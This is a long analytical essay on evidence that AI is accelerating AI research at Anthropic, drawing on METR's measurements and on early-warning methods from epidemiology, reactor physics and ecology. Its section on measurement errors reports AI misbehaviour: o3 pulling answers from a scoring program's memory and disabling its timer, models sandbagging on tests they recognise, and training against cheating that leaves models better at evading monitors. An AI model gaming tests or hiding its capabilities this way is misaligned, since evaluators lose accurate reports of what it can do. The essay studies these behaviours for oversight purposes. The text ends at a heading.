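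METR's conclusion already allows for that. METR credits other factors with part of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI with most of the acceleration now. If both are true and the line is fairly straight, the effect of the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's grew. Plausibly it did, because a company gets only a temporary boost from shifting computation to reinforcement learning, and something else has to sustain the pace afterwards. dprkay suggests that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training computation that the share may be impossible to double again. METR saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and could judge whether this happened, but outsiders cannot check.

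OpenAI's record is a partial test of METR's attribution, since if AI assistance can double the pace of research, companies that use it heavily should all speed up. OpenAI's researchers also rely on agents, yet on nostalgebraist's account the company has had only one break in its trend, in 2024. So far this is weak evidence against METR's attribution, because OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its staff only in June 2026, and models that benefited from their work may not be public yet.

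### One jump or a faster trend

Sceptics have also argued that Anthropic's public models show a single step up and no lasting change. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier AECI trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above that trend, within the margin of error. If Mythos Preview had made research much faster, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to be clearly above the trend too.

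Model size could explain the jump in scores. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Todd considered size one of the most plausible explanations and did not think faster research by Anthropic's staff was the cause. An increase in size can raise scores once without changing how quickly later models improve.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models supported this reading but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. Those models continue to improve at the faster rate after the step. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

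The data fit a combination of the two. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. These estimates depend on a handful of models and on which ones are included, so they are not better than METR's. But they show that part of the measured acceleration could come from one large model. At 1.65 times the old pace, the uplift needed falls from 7.8 to 5.3.

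The Opus line has meanwhile been catching up with the Mythos line, rising by almost 35 points a year on dprkay's chart. Distillation from Mythos into the smaller models could be the cause, and their recent progress would then be another delayed effect of the same jump. dprkay thinks distillation explains only part of the rise, because the newest Opus model scores close to the Mythos trend.

### Progress on well-specified tasks

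Even a real doubling might not extend to all kinds of work. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure and that companies can most easily train models to do. Ramez Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data, described earlier, suggests that models' reliability on the jobs that staff assign them has improved far more slowly than benchmark trends imply. If so, the AECI could rise twice as fast while models hardly improved at the most open-ended parts of research.

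However, the feedback loop can run on well-specified work, such as making training cheaper. Naam's evidence also comes from a different company and relies on a measure that is very sensitive to badly specified jobs. This evidence counts more against the idea that AI has become twice as useful everywhere than against METR's narrower claim about the pace at Anthropic.

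## False alarms, measurement errors and gamed indicators

The published case for a speed-up at Anthropic relies heavily on one index, and any indicator can mislead. A false alarm is a warning of a self-accelerating process that has not begun, and a missed alarm is a failure to warn of one that has. Errors that grow or shrink from one model to the next are the most dangerous because they change the slope of the trend.

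### Leaked answers and practised tasks

Contamination occurs when a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Errors in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, can help reveal contamination. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent would suggest that the model had memorised the faulty answers.

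Contamination probably gets worse as a public test ages, because newer models train on more recent text, which may include discussions of the test. But a high score alone doesn't prove contamination. METR checked whether contamination explained DeepSeek-V3's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that it did not.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test, without using the test itself. The model does improve at those tasks, but its score then overstates its progress elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes this likely even if nobody intends it, because it works best on tasks that a program can check, and those are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses automatic tests to score fixes to real software. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that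 passed.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI. METR, by contrast, considered whether Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Both could be true if Anthropic trains for its own tests and neglects public ones.

### Cheating on the scoring

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its code instead found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing system, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Taken at face value, the result would have looked like a major advance in efficiency.

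In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

METR excludes any successful cheating it detects from its published results. To estimate how much it was missing, it compared two detection methods on a set of runs by an older Claude model. One method looked for suspiciously high scores and found three cases. The other used an AI monitor and found four, including two that the first method had also found. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6. The methods found five different cases between them, so they probably both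 missed about one. They may have missed more if both methods tend to miss the same subtle tricks.

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to count it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
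| Count them as failures | 40% |

The model's 50 per cent time horizon could therefore be longer or shorter than these tasks, or the same length. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. If newer models cheat more, counting their cheating as success makes the measured trend in time horizons too steep. Counting it all as failure could make the trend too flat, because a model may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly.

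### New tests and optimistic answers

A measured trend can also change because the test changed. METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 raised the measured pace of progress since 2023 by 26 per cent, so anyone comparing the new figure with the old one could have mistaken a better test for faster progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the update showed how important it is to define which tasks a suite should represent.

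Surveys of AI users have a different weakness, which is that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Asking users to compare two models may be safer than asking how much one model helps. Anthropic's staff reported a median twofold gain in productivity from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. If they exaggerated both figures by the same proportion, Mythos Preview still made them twice as productive as Opus 4.6 did.

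A small experiment gives some support to that ratio. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had a capable model, the design avoids the problem that ruined METR's second productivity trial, in which many developers refused to work without AI. But the experiment covers only one easily scored task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

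### Reading the Mythos jump as it happened

Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Observers had to interpret this sudden jump before they knew what would follow. In spring 2026, Todd considered four explanations for it.

- **Chance or catching up.** One model says little about a trend, and Anthropic had previously been behind on the ECI.
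- **A larger training run.** The high cost of using Mythos suggested a much bigger model, and Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate.
- **General agentic skill.** Models might have become better at planning and error correction in general, in which case scores on long tasks would keep accelerating.
- **Automated research.** AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was progressing three times as fast.

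Todd thought the first two most plausible but did not rule out the others. The main argument against automated research was that only earlier models were available to help build Mythos, and even the twofold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated from Opus 4.6 was too small to triple the pace of progress. Todd and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also doubted the fourfold estimate for Mythos.

Two estimates that disagreed about whether a jump had occurred were based on the same data, so they were not independent evidence. An outside estimate placed Mythos on the existing ECI trend, while Anthropic's own index placed it far above that index's trend. But a reader pointed out to Todd that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. The conversion was also shaky, because Anthropic had reportedly set the scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI had.

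Todd listed Mythos's time horizon among the things to watch over the next three months, and expected a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours based on the AECI score. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours was too uncertain to confirm or contradict that prediction.

Evidence from later in the year bears differently on each explanation.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
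| Chance or catching up | A return to the old trend | Claude Opus 4.7 came close to it, but later unreleased models did not |
| Larger training run | One jump, then the old slope | A jump fits the data, but with a steeper slope after it |
| General agentic skill | Time horizons that double ever faster | The doubling time was no shorter in November than in January |
| Automated research | Lasting acceleration as AI improves | METR measured 1.9 times the old pace and credited most of the speed-up to AI |

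Todd may still have been right about Mythos, since a larger model could explain most of the jump. But progress could have been faster afterwards, whatever caused the jump. The argument about timing applied only to help from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's researchers then had Mythos to help them build its successors.

### Missed alarms

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, for example because a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers call this sandbagging. In November 2026 METR published a study of 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake. A model has to recognise a test before it can treat it differently from real work, but recognising a test doesn't show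 that the model will underperform on it. METR has also collected examples of sandbagging, though researchers prompted some of them and others arose naturally.

Even occasional sandbagging could distort measured time horizons. If the model in the earlier example deliberately failed one attempt in five, its measured horizon would fall from 2 hours 8 minutes to about 1 hour 11 minutes. At the doubling time reported in November, that would hide about three months of progress. A constant rate of sandbagging would only shift the measured curve later, but a rising rate could flatten the curve and hide a real acceleration.

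Tests that models have nearly mastered cause missed alarms without any deception. The best GPT models scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU in 2023, 88.7 in 2024 and 90.2 in 2025. Broader indices showed progress speeding up in 2024, but the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 2.3 points to 1.5, which looks like a slowdown. Faulty questions limit scores to about 93 per cent, so the gap between the score and that limit is more informative. It shrank by about 35 per cent in each of the two years. Anthropic's internal tests have the same problem. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that it was less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

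Capability indices add harder benchmarks to avoid this, but they may still hide acceleration. dprkay suggests that their scores could be biased towards straight lines, because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models in response to benchmarks.

Outsiders can also miss an acceleration because the strongest models are unreleased. They could have missed one at Anthropic if METR had not published scores for Anthropic's internal models.

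Careful observers have often underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic, but with enough uncertainty that the top of Greenblatt's range could still prove right. Within weeks, Cotra found that a January forecast of time horizons was much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. These cases are not a fair sample, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed.

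Some of these low expectations came from trying to avoid false alarms. Greenblatt and Todd had good reason to discount what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. But observers who discount every early sign will also discount the true ones, and they can only guess how much to discount. Nobody could tell from METR's 2025 trial how much Anthropic's researchers were overestimating AI's help a year later, when the models were far better.

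### Reasons to report more and to report less

Signs of acceleration can attract investors. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures on code and research speed in *When AI builds itself* were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. Even in independent tests, small choices can have large financial effects. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* says that markets move on small changes in AI assessments, and that a few tweaks to METR's tests might have meaningfully changed its result.

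Safety rules create the opposite incentive. Once progress passes a threshold, a company may have to add safeguards or delay a model, and regulators may take more interest in it. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below twofold, while the private version expressed less certainty. The company's February report used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error may have been innocent, but it made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the report's evidence did not establish this.

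Both incentives can affect the same statement. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the US) that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors could read that as a promise of rapid growth or as a warning of costly restrictions. Anthropic's leaders have also called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports their case.

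Knowing the incentives behind a claim helps in judging it, but doesn't show that anyone has distorted the figures. A claim of rapid acceleration is more credible in a safety report, where it could create new obligations, than in a sales pitch. For the same reason, a company's claim that it is still below a threshold needs more evidence than an admission that it has crossed one.

### Goodhart's law and the cost of faking

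In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once authorities use it for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, if Anthropic rewarded staff for how many lines of code they write, which it says it does not, they could ask Claude for longer programs, and the amount of code would rise without any gain in research.

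Goodhart's law also applies to attempts to stop cheating. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it exploiting a test, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training against such exploits sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better.

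An indicator is harder to game if faking it costs nearly as much as making real progress.

| Indicator | Easy way to inflate it | What limits faking |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | Write longer or unnecessary code | Very little |
| Staff surveys | Give optimistic answers | Very little |
| Benchmark scores | Train on similar tasks | New tasks that developers have not seen |
| Training efficiency | Tune the method to one target | Outsiders can repeat the training on other targets |
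| Revenue | Count partners' sales in full | Customers have to pay, and auditors can check |
| Proofs of open problems | Choose easy or obscure problems | Computers can check proofs, and experts can judge their importance |

The indicators that are hardest to fake, such as revenue and discoveries, usually change late. Staff surveys and the amount of code written change early but are easy to inflate, so observers who want early warning have to use some indicators they can't fully trust.

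Using indicators that are hard to fake protects mainly against false alarms. A company would have to produce a proof that passes inspection to fake a solution to a famous problem, but it could conceal a real solution just by keeping the proof secret.

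## Early warning in epidemics, chain reactions and ecosystems

Epidemiologists, nuclear engineers and ecologists have watched for runaway change for decades and have often been able to check their warnings against what happened. AI researchers can borrow some of their methods, but AI progress differs from epidemics, reactors and ecosystems in ways that limit how well those methods work.

### The reproduction number

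The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it's below 1. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that R alone doesn't determine how fast a disease spreads, because R measures infections per generation, not per day. With an R of 2, new infections double every 5 days if people pass the disease on 5 days after catching it, but every 30 days if they take 30.

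Epidemiologists can calculate R from the growth rate of cases, r, and the generation time, T, which is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If the generation time were the same for everyone,

R = e^(rT)

*High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) estimated that infections in Wuhan grew by about 34 per cent a day in January 2020. This corresponds to an exponential growth rate, r, of 0.29 per day and a doubling time of 2.4 days. With a generation time of 7.5 days, the reproduction number, R, is e^(0.29 × 7.5), or 8.8.

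In reality, some people pass the virus on sooner than others. Early transmission speeds up growth, so a given growth rate requires a smaller R. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives a formula for a disease with a latent period, before a person becomes infectious, followed by an infectious period. If their average lengths are L and D,

R = (1 + rL) · (1 + rD)

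| Assumption | R if r = 0.10 | R if r = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes the virus on after exactly 7.5 days | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Latent and infectious periods average 3.75 days each | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The lower growth rate comes from earlier studies of Wuhan, which estimated a doubling time of six to seven days. Sanche and colleagues tried a wide range of latent and infectious periods and got a median R of 5.7, with an interval of 3.8 to 8.9.

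The size of R is therefore uncertain even when the growth rate is known, but every version of the calculation puts R above 1 if cases are growing. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) also reports that a wrong generation time distorts estimates of R least when R is close to 1.

AI researchers don't have this advantage, because AI also improves when people do all the research. The closest equivalent in epidemics is an outbreak in which travellers keep bringing in new cases. Cases can then rise even if local R is below 1, and Gostic and colleagues warn that estimates of R are likely to be inaccurate. Human research similarly adds to AI progress from outside the feedback loop, so analysts have to subtract its contribution to tell how strong the feedback is.

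Epidemiologists also have trouble choosing which weeks of data to use. In Ma's simulated outbreak, a few weeks of data gave a noisy growth rate, and a longer period gave one that was too low because growth slows as people become immune. Ma concludes that there is no reliable way to choose the period. Anyone picking a baseline for AI progress faces a similar choice with far fewer data points.

### What early COVID-19 surveillance missed

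Reporting delays can make a growing outbreak look as if it is shrinking, for example when infections double every three days but reports take several days to arrive.

| | 3 days ago | 2 days ago | Yesterday | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New infections | 100 | 126 | 159 | 200 |
| Share reported so far | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Infections reported so far | 90 | 76 | 48 | 20 |

Infections have doubled, but the reported number has fallen by more than three-quarters because many reports haven't arrived yet. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* simulated a first wave and found that estimates of R were much too low when they didn't fully correct for missing reports. The simplest solution is to ignore the most recent days. Epidemiologists can also use past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come.

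Unreleased AI models hide recent progress in the same way. Epidemiologists can learn the usual delay from thousands of past cases, but AI companies release few models and can decide when to release them.

Missing some infections altogether does less harm. According to Gostic and colleagues, estimates of R stay accurate if the share of infections that health services detect is constant, but not if it changes. In early 2020 that share changed quickly as testing expanded.

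Surveillance caught the outbreak early but missed most of its spread. Chinese authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a pneumonia cluster on 31 December 2019, and researchers had identified the virus by 8 January. However, *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimates that only about 5 per cent of infections in Wuhan between 1 and 22 January became known cases.

Other countries mostly tested people who had symptoms and a travel link to China. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that by 8 March health services had detected about 9 in 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in 1,000 in Europe. In the Seattle area, the virus had probably circulated for four to six weeks before anyone found it in a person who had not travelled, according to *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington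 State*.

American health officials also tracked how many people sought care for respiratory illness, a measure that didn't depend on travel. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* reports that these systems showed nothing unusual at first because seasonal flu accounted for so much of the illness. AI's early contribution to research could be similarly hard to see while larger budgets and more chips drive most of the progress.

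Because Wuhan's data were poor, Sanche and colleagues estimated the outbreak's growth rate from the dates when infected travellers from Wuhan first reached 26 other provinces, where testing was better. They then checked the result against deaths in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. Deaths lag behind infections but are harder to miss, and they were growing at 0.22 to 0.27 a day, far above the earlier estimates of 0.10 to 0.14 for infections. AI researchers can likewise compare indicators that have different weaknesses, such as staff surveys and the cost of each efficiency gain.

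Officials were slow to act even on what they knew. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that an independent panel found the outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. At Wuhan's rate of growth, infections could have increased tenfold in that time.

### Approaching a chain reaction

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, stays level if k is 1 and grows if k is above 1, so k is the reactor's equivalent of R.

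Engineers can measure how close a reactor is to the threshold before it gets there. If a steady source adds neutrons while k is below 1, the number of neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). This is 10 times the level from the source alone when k is 0.9, and 100 times when k is 0.99. The inverse of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Operators can plot that inverse at each step to estimate where the reactor will become critical (k = 1).

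Enrico Fermi's team worked this way on Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial nuclear reactor. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers under the stands of a sports field, measured the neutrons as the pile grew, and predicted which layer would make it critical. On 2 December 1942 the physicist George Weil pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each step the count rose and levelled off, and Fermi compared it with his prediction. Before lunch an automatic safety rod dropped because someone had set its limit too low, a false alarm that did little harm. That afternoon the count rose without levelling off. With k at about 1.0006, it doubled roughly every two minutes until Fermi ordered the reaction stopped.

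Fermi could change one thing at a time, see the effect within minutes and reverse it. AI companies change their models, staff and computing power at the same time, and the effect on the next model can take months to appear. They also have no measured value of k for their research. A company could still increase AI's role in stages and predict the effect of each stage. A result well above the prediction would be a warning.

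### How delayed neutrons buy time

The reactor period is the time a reactor's power takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. It is roughly

generation time ÷ (k − 1)

Most neutrons emerge at the moment an atom splits. In reactors that slow neutrons down before they cause further splits, these "prompt" neutrons have a generation time between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second. With the longer of those times and a k of 1.001, the period would be 0.1 seconds, and power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator to react.

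Reactors are controllable because a small share of neutrons emerges later, from the decay of the fragments. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives this share as 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. These neutrons have an average generation time of 12.5 seconds, which raises the average for all neutrons to about 0.08 seconds. With k still at 1.001, the period is about 80 seconds, and power takes nearly a minute to double.

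This protection works only while the reaction needs delayed neutrons to keep going. Once k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt criticality. A fuller calculation that tracks prompt and delayed neutrons separately shows how the period changes.

| k | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.0065 | 1.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor period | 69 s | 15 s | 3.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |

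An increase in k of less than 1 per cent shortens the period from over a minute to a tenth of a second. The period doesn't suddenly jump at prompt criticality, and much of the time to react has gone before that point. DOE's *Reactor Kinetics* describes prompt criticality as a convenient marker for the point where prompt neutrons take over from delayed ones in setting the speed of the chain reaction.

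Training runs, safety tests and human review slow the feedback from AI to AI research in much the same way. In the earlier example from Burtsev, a small lead took 1.9 years to double when the delay was half a year. If the delay fell to one month, the lead would double in under four months, even though each improvement would be no more productive.

The delays in a reactor come from radioactive decay, which an operator can't speed up, so engineers know how much time they will have. The comparison with AI fails on this point because AI companies have strong reasons to shorten their delays. AI systems can help them do it, so a safe margin measured this year might no longer exist next year.

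### The length of each improvement cycle

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes cycle length central to the theory of an intelligence explosion. The growth equations described earlier treat improvement as continuous, and some of them reach infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that real improvement comes in steps, because someone has to build a better system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of each cycle the "generation time".

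If the generation time is fixed, capability can't become infinite by any finite date, because only a finite number of cycles fit into the available time and each adds a finite amount. For growth to reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fit into 2 years, but the total length of cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The gains also have to add up without limit, but they needn't increase from one cycle to the next.

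Nobody expects cycles to shrink to zero length. Suppose each cycle makes a company's models 50 per cent better by some measure. The first cycle takes six months, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Progress starts at about 2.3-fold a year, speeds up for a little over four years and then settles at about 130-fold a year. Ord considers this kind of path plausible, with steady growth at human speed followed by acceleration, steady growth at machine speed and finally a plateau.

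Shrinking doubling times are therefore weaker evidence of hyperbolic growth than they seemed in the earlier discussion of curves. If models improve 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold in successive six-month cycles, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5, although the cycles are no shorter. This growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. The practical difference may be small, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which Ord warns would be dangerous.

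Shorter cycles are still a useful warning sign, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report them. The reports would have to specify which cycle they cover, because redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, while improving its initial training takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest cycles probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes.

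A shorter delay between a discovery and its use in the next round of research, with no drop in the gain from each round, would be a stronger sign of shorter cycles than more frequent releases. A company that releases models twice as often, each with half the usual improvement, may be dividing the same work into smaller parts.

Even good measurements of cycle length couldn't show whether growth will keep accelerating. In Ord's analysis, that depends on the whole future path of the process, because weak returns over one range can be followed by strong returns later, or strong returns by weak ones. A measured return above the threshold is evidence, but not proof, that an explosion is under way.

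### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists often want to predict sudden changes in ecosystems that have been stable. A clear lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then quickly turn murky. The water may look much the same until shortly before the change, but the lake takes longer to recover from small disturbances such as storms, which ecologists call critical slowing down.

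As recovery slows, ordinary measurements become more autocorrelated, because each reading is more like the one before, and more variable, because disturbances accumulate. In the simplest model, a fixed share of any disturbance remains after a month, and that share equals the autocorrelation between monthly readings.

| Share of a disturbance left after a month | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
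| Months to recover halfway | 1 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Variance, relative to that of the monthly shocks | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 |

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that such signs could precede sudden changes in systems as different as ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. Some of the evidence came from Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), who found that fluctuations slowed down before all eight of the ancient climate shifts they examined.

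*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports a later test of the idea on a whole lake. The researchers gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

But the method works only when a system approaches its tipping point gradually. A large enough shock can push a system over the edge while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, studied abrupt warmings during the last ice age and found no sign of slower recovery beforehand. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

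False positives are also common. Variance can rise just because storms get stronger, with no change in how well the lake recovers. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, ran simulations in which some stable systems collapsed purely by chance. The records of those collapses often seemed to contain a warning, so researchers who look only at systems that collapsed will overestimate how well the signals work. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most did no better than chance.

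Applying the method to AI would be harder still. AI capabilities keep rising instead of returning to a normal state as a lake does, so analysts would have to study departures from an estimated trend. They would also need far more data. With 20 readings, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, so even a rise to 0.8 could be chance. New models come out at irregular intervals, and the variation between them depends partly on what companies choose to build.

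In theory, AI research could show a related kind of slowing as it approached self-sustaining improvement. Below the threshold in Burtsev's model, the effect of a small extra gain fades more slowly as the reproduction number approaches 1. In a simplified version, 12.5 per cent of the gain remains after three cycles if the number is 0.5, but 73 per cent remains if it is 0.9. To measure this, a company would have to run two matching research programmes and give the improvement to only one. It might be able to do that with small models that take hours to train, but the result might not hold for much larger frontier models.

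## How much warning time the signs could give

A warning helps only if people can act on it before it is too late. The usable warning time is

W = T − (m + p + d + a)

After an indicator reaches a given level, people have to measure it, report the result, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If these steps together take longer than the time left for an effective response, even a perfectly accurate warning comes too late.

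METR's work at Anthropic gives real values for the first two delays. According to Bot Mutiny's dates, METR took 12 weeks from starting work to publishing its conclusions on 5 November 2026. If the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, as METR thinks plausible, the public learned of this just over 16 weeks late. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. A weaker signal came about six weeks before METR's report, when the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz points out.

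METR estimates that the acceleration began in October 2025, and a measurement of it was published a year later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a new slope can take most of a year to distinguish from noise.

### If acceleration feeds on itself

Suppose the progress multiplier, v, doubles each time AI research makes D years' worth of progress at the old pace. If D is 1 and v has reached 2, the next year's worth takes about four months and raises v to 4. The year's worth after that takes about two months. The multiplier then grows in proportion to its own square,

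dv/dt = (ln 2 / D) · v²

and it reaches infinity after T = D / (v · ln 2) years. The table subtracts three months for measuring and reporting and six for deciding. It assumes, generously, that acting on the decision takes no time.

| Months left | v = 1.1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1, before delays | 15.7 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| D = 1, after delays | 6.7 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| D = 2, before delays | 31.5 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
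| D = 2, after delays | 22.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

If D = 1, a doubled pace comes too late to serve as a warning. A multiplier of 1.1 would leave more than six months, but nobody can measure one reliably. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same data. Readings also go out of date quickly. If D is 1 and v is 2 when a measurement begins, v will have passed 3 by the time the result comes out three months later.

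This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. No real pace becomes infinite, but measuring T to a tenfold pace instead would shorten it by less than two months if D = 1. The value of D matters far more, and nobody has measured it. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency took a year at first and raised the growth rate by only 7 per cent. D would then be about 10, and seven years would remain once the pace had doubled.

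D can be roughly estimated from two readings of v. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infers from METR's report that AI had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In one variant of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume a figure of 1.2 for May. Together these imply a D of about 1.4 and 14 months left from November. But no current method could distinguish a May figure of 1.1 from one of 1.4, and the first would leave 11 months while the second would leave 28.

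### If acceleration levels off

Diminishing returns could stop the acceleration before it gets far. Suppose v can't rise above 4, and each year's worth of old-pace progress closes half the remaining gap to 4. Starting from 2, v rises to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75.

| Months after v = 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 3.1 | 6.5 | Infinite | |
| D = 2 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Levels off at 4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

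After six months, the path that levels off is slightly ahead of the explosive path with D = 2. An observer would need until about the end of the year to tell them apart, and longer with realistic noise.

But the deadline for a response may not depend on whether progress becomes explosive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events that people mean when they talk about "timelines", including the point when AI has taken over AI research and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A dangerous capability could bring the point of no return at any pace of progress. Suppose that point is four years away at the old pace, and v is 2 today.

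| Path from v = 2 | Months until the capability arrives | After nine months of delays |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 24 | 15 |
| Levels off at 4 | 15 | 6 |
| D = 2 | 13 | 4 |
| D = 1 | 8 | −1 |

Only two months separate the path that levels off from the explosive path with D = 2. In this example, waiting to see whether the acceleration continues would use up most of the warning time and gain very little.

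### The AI 2027 scenario

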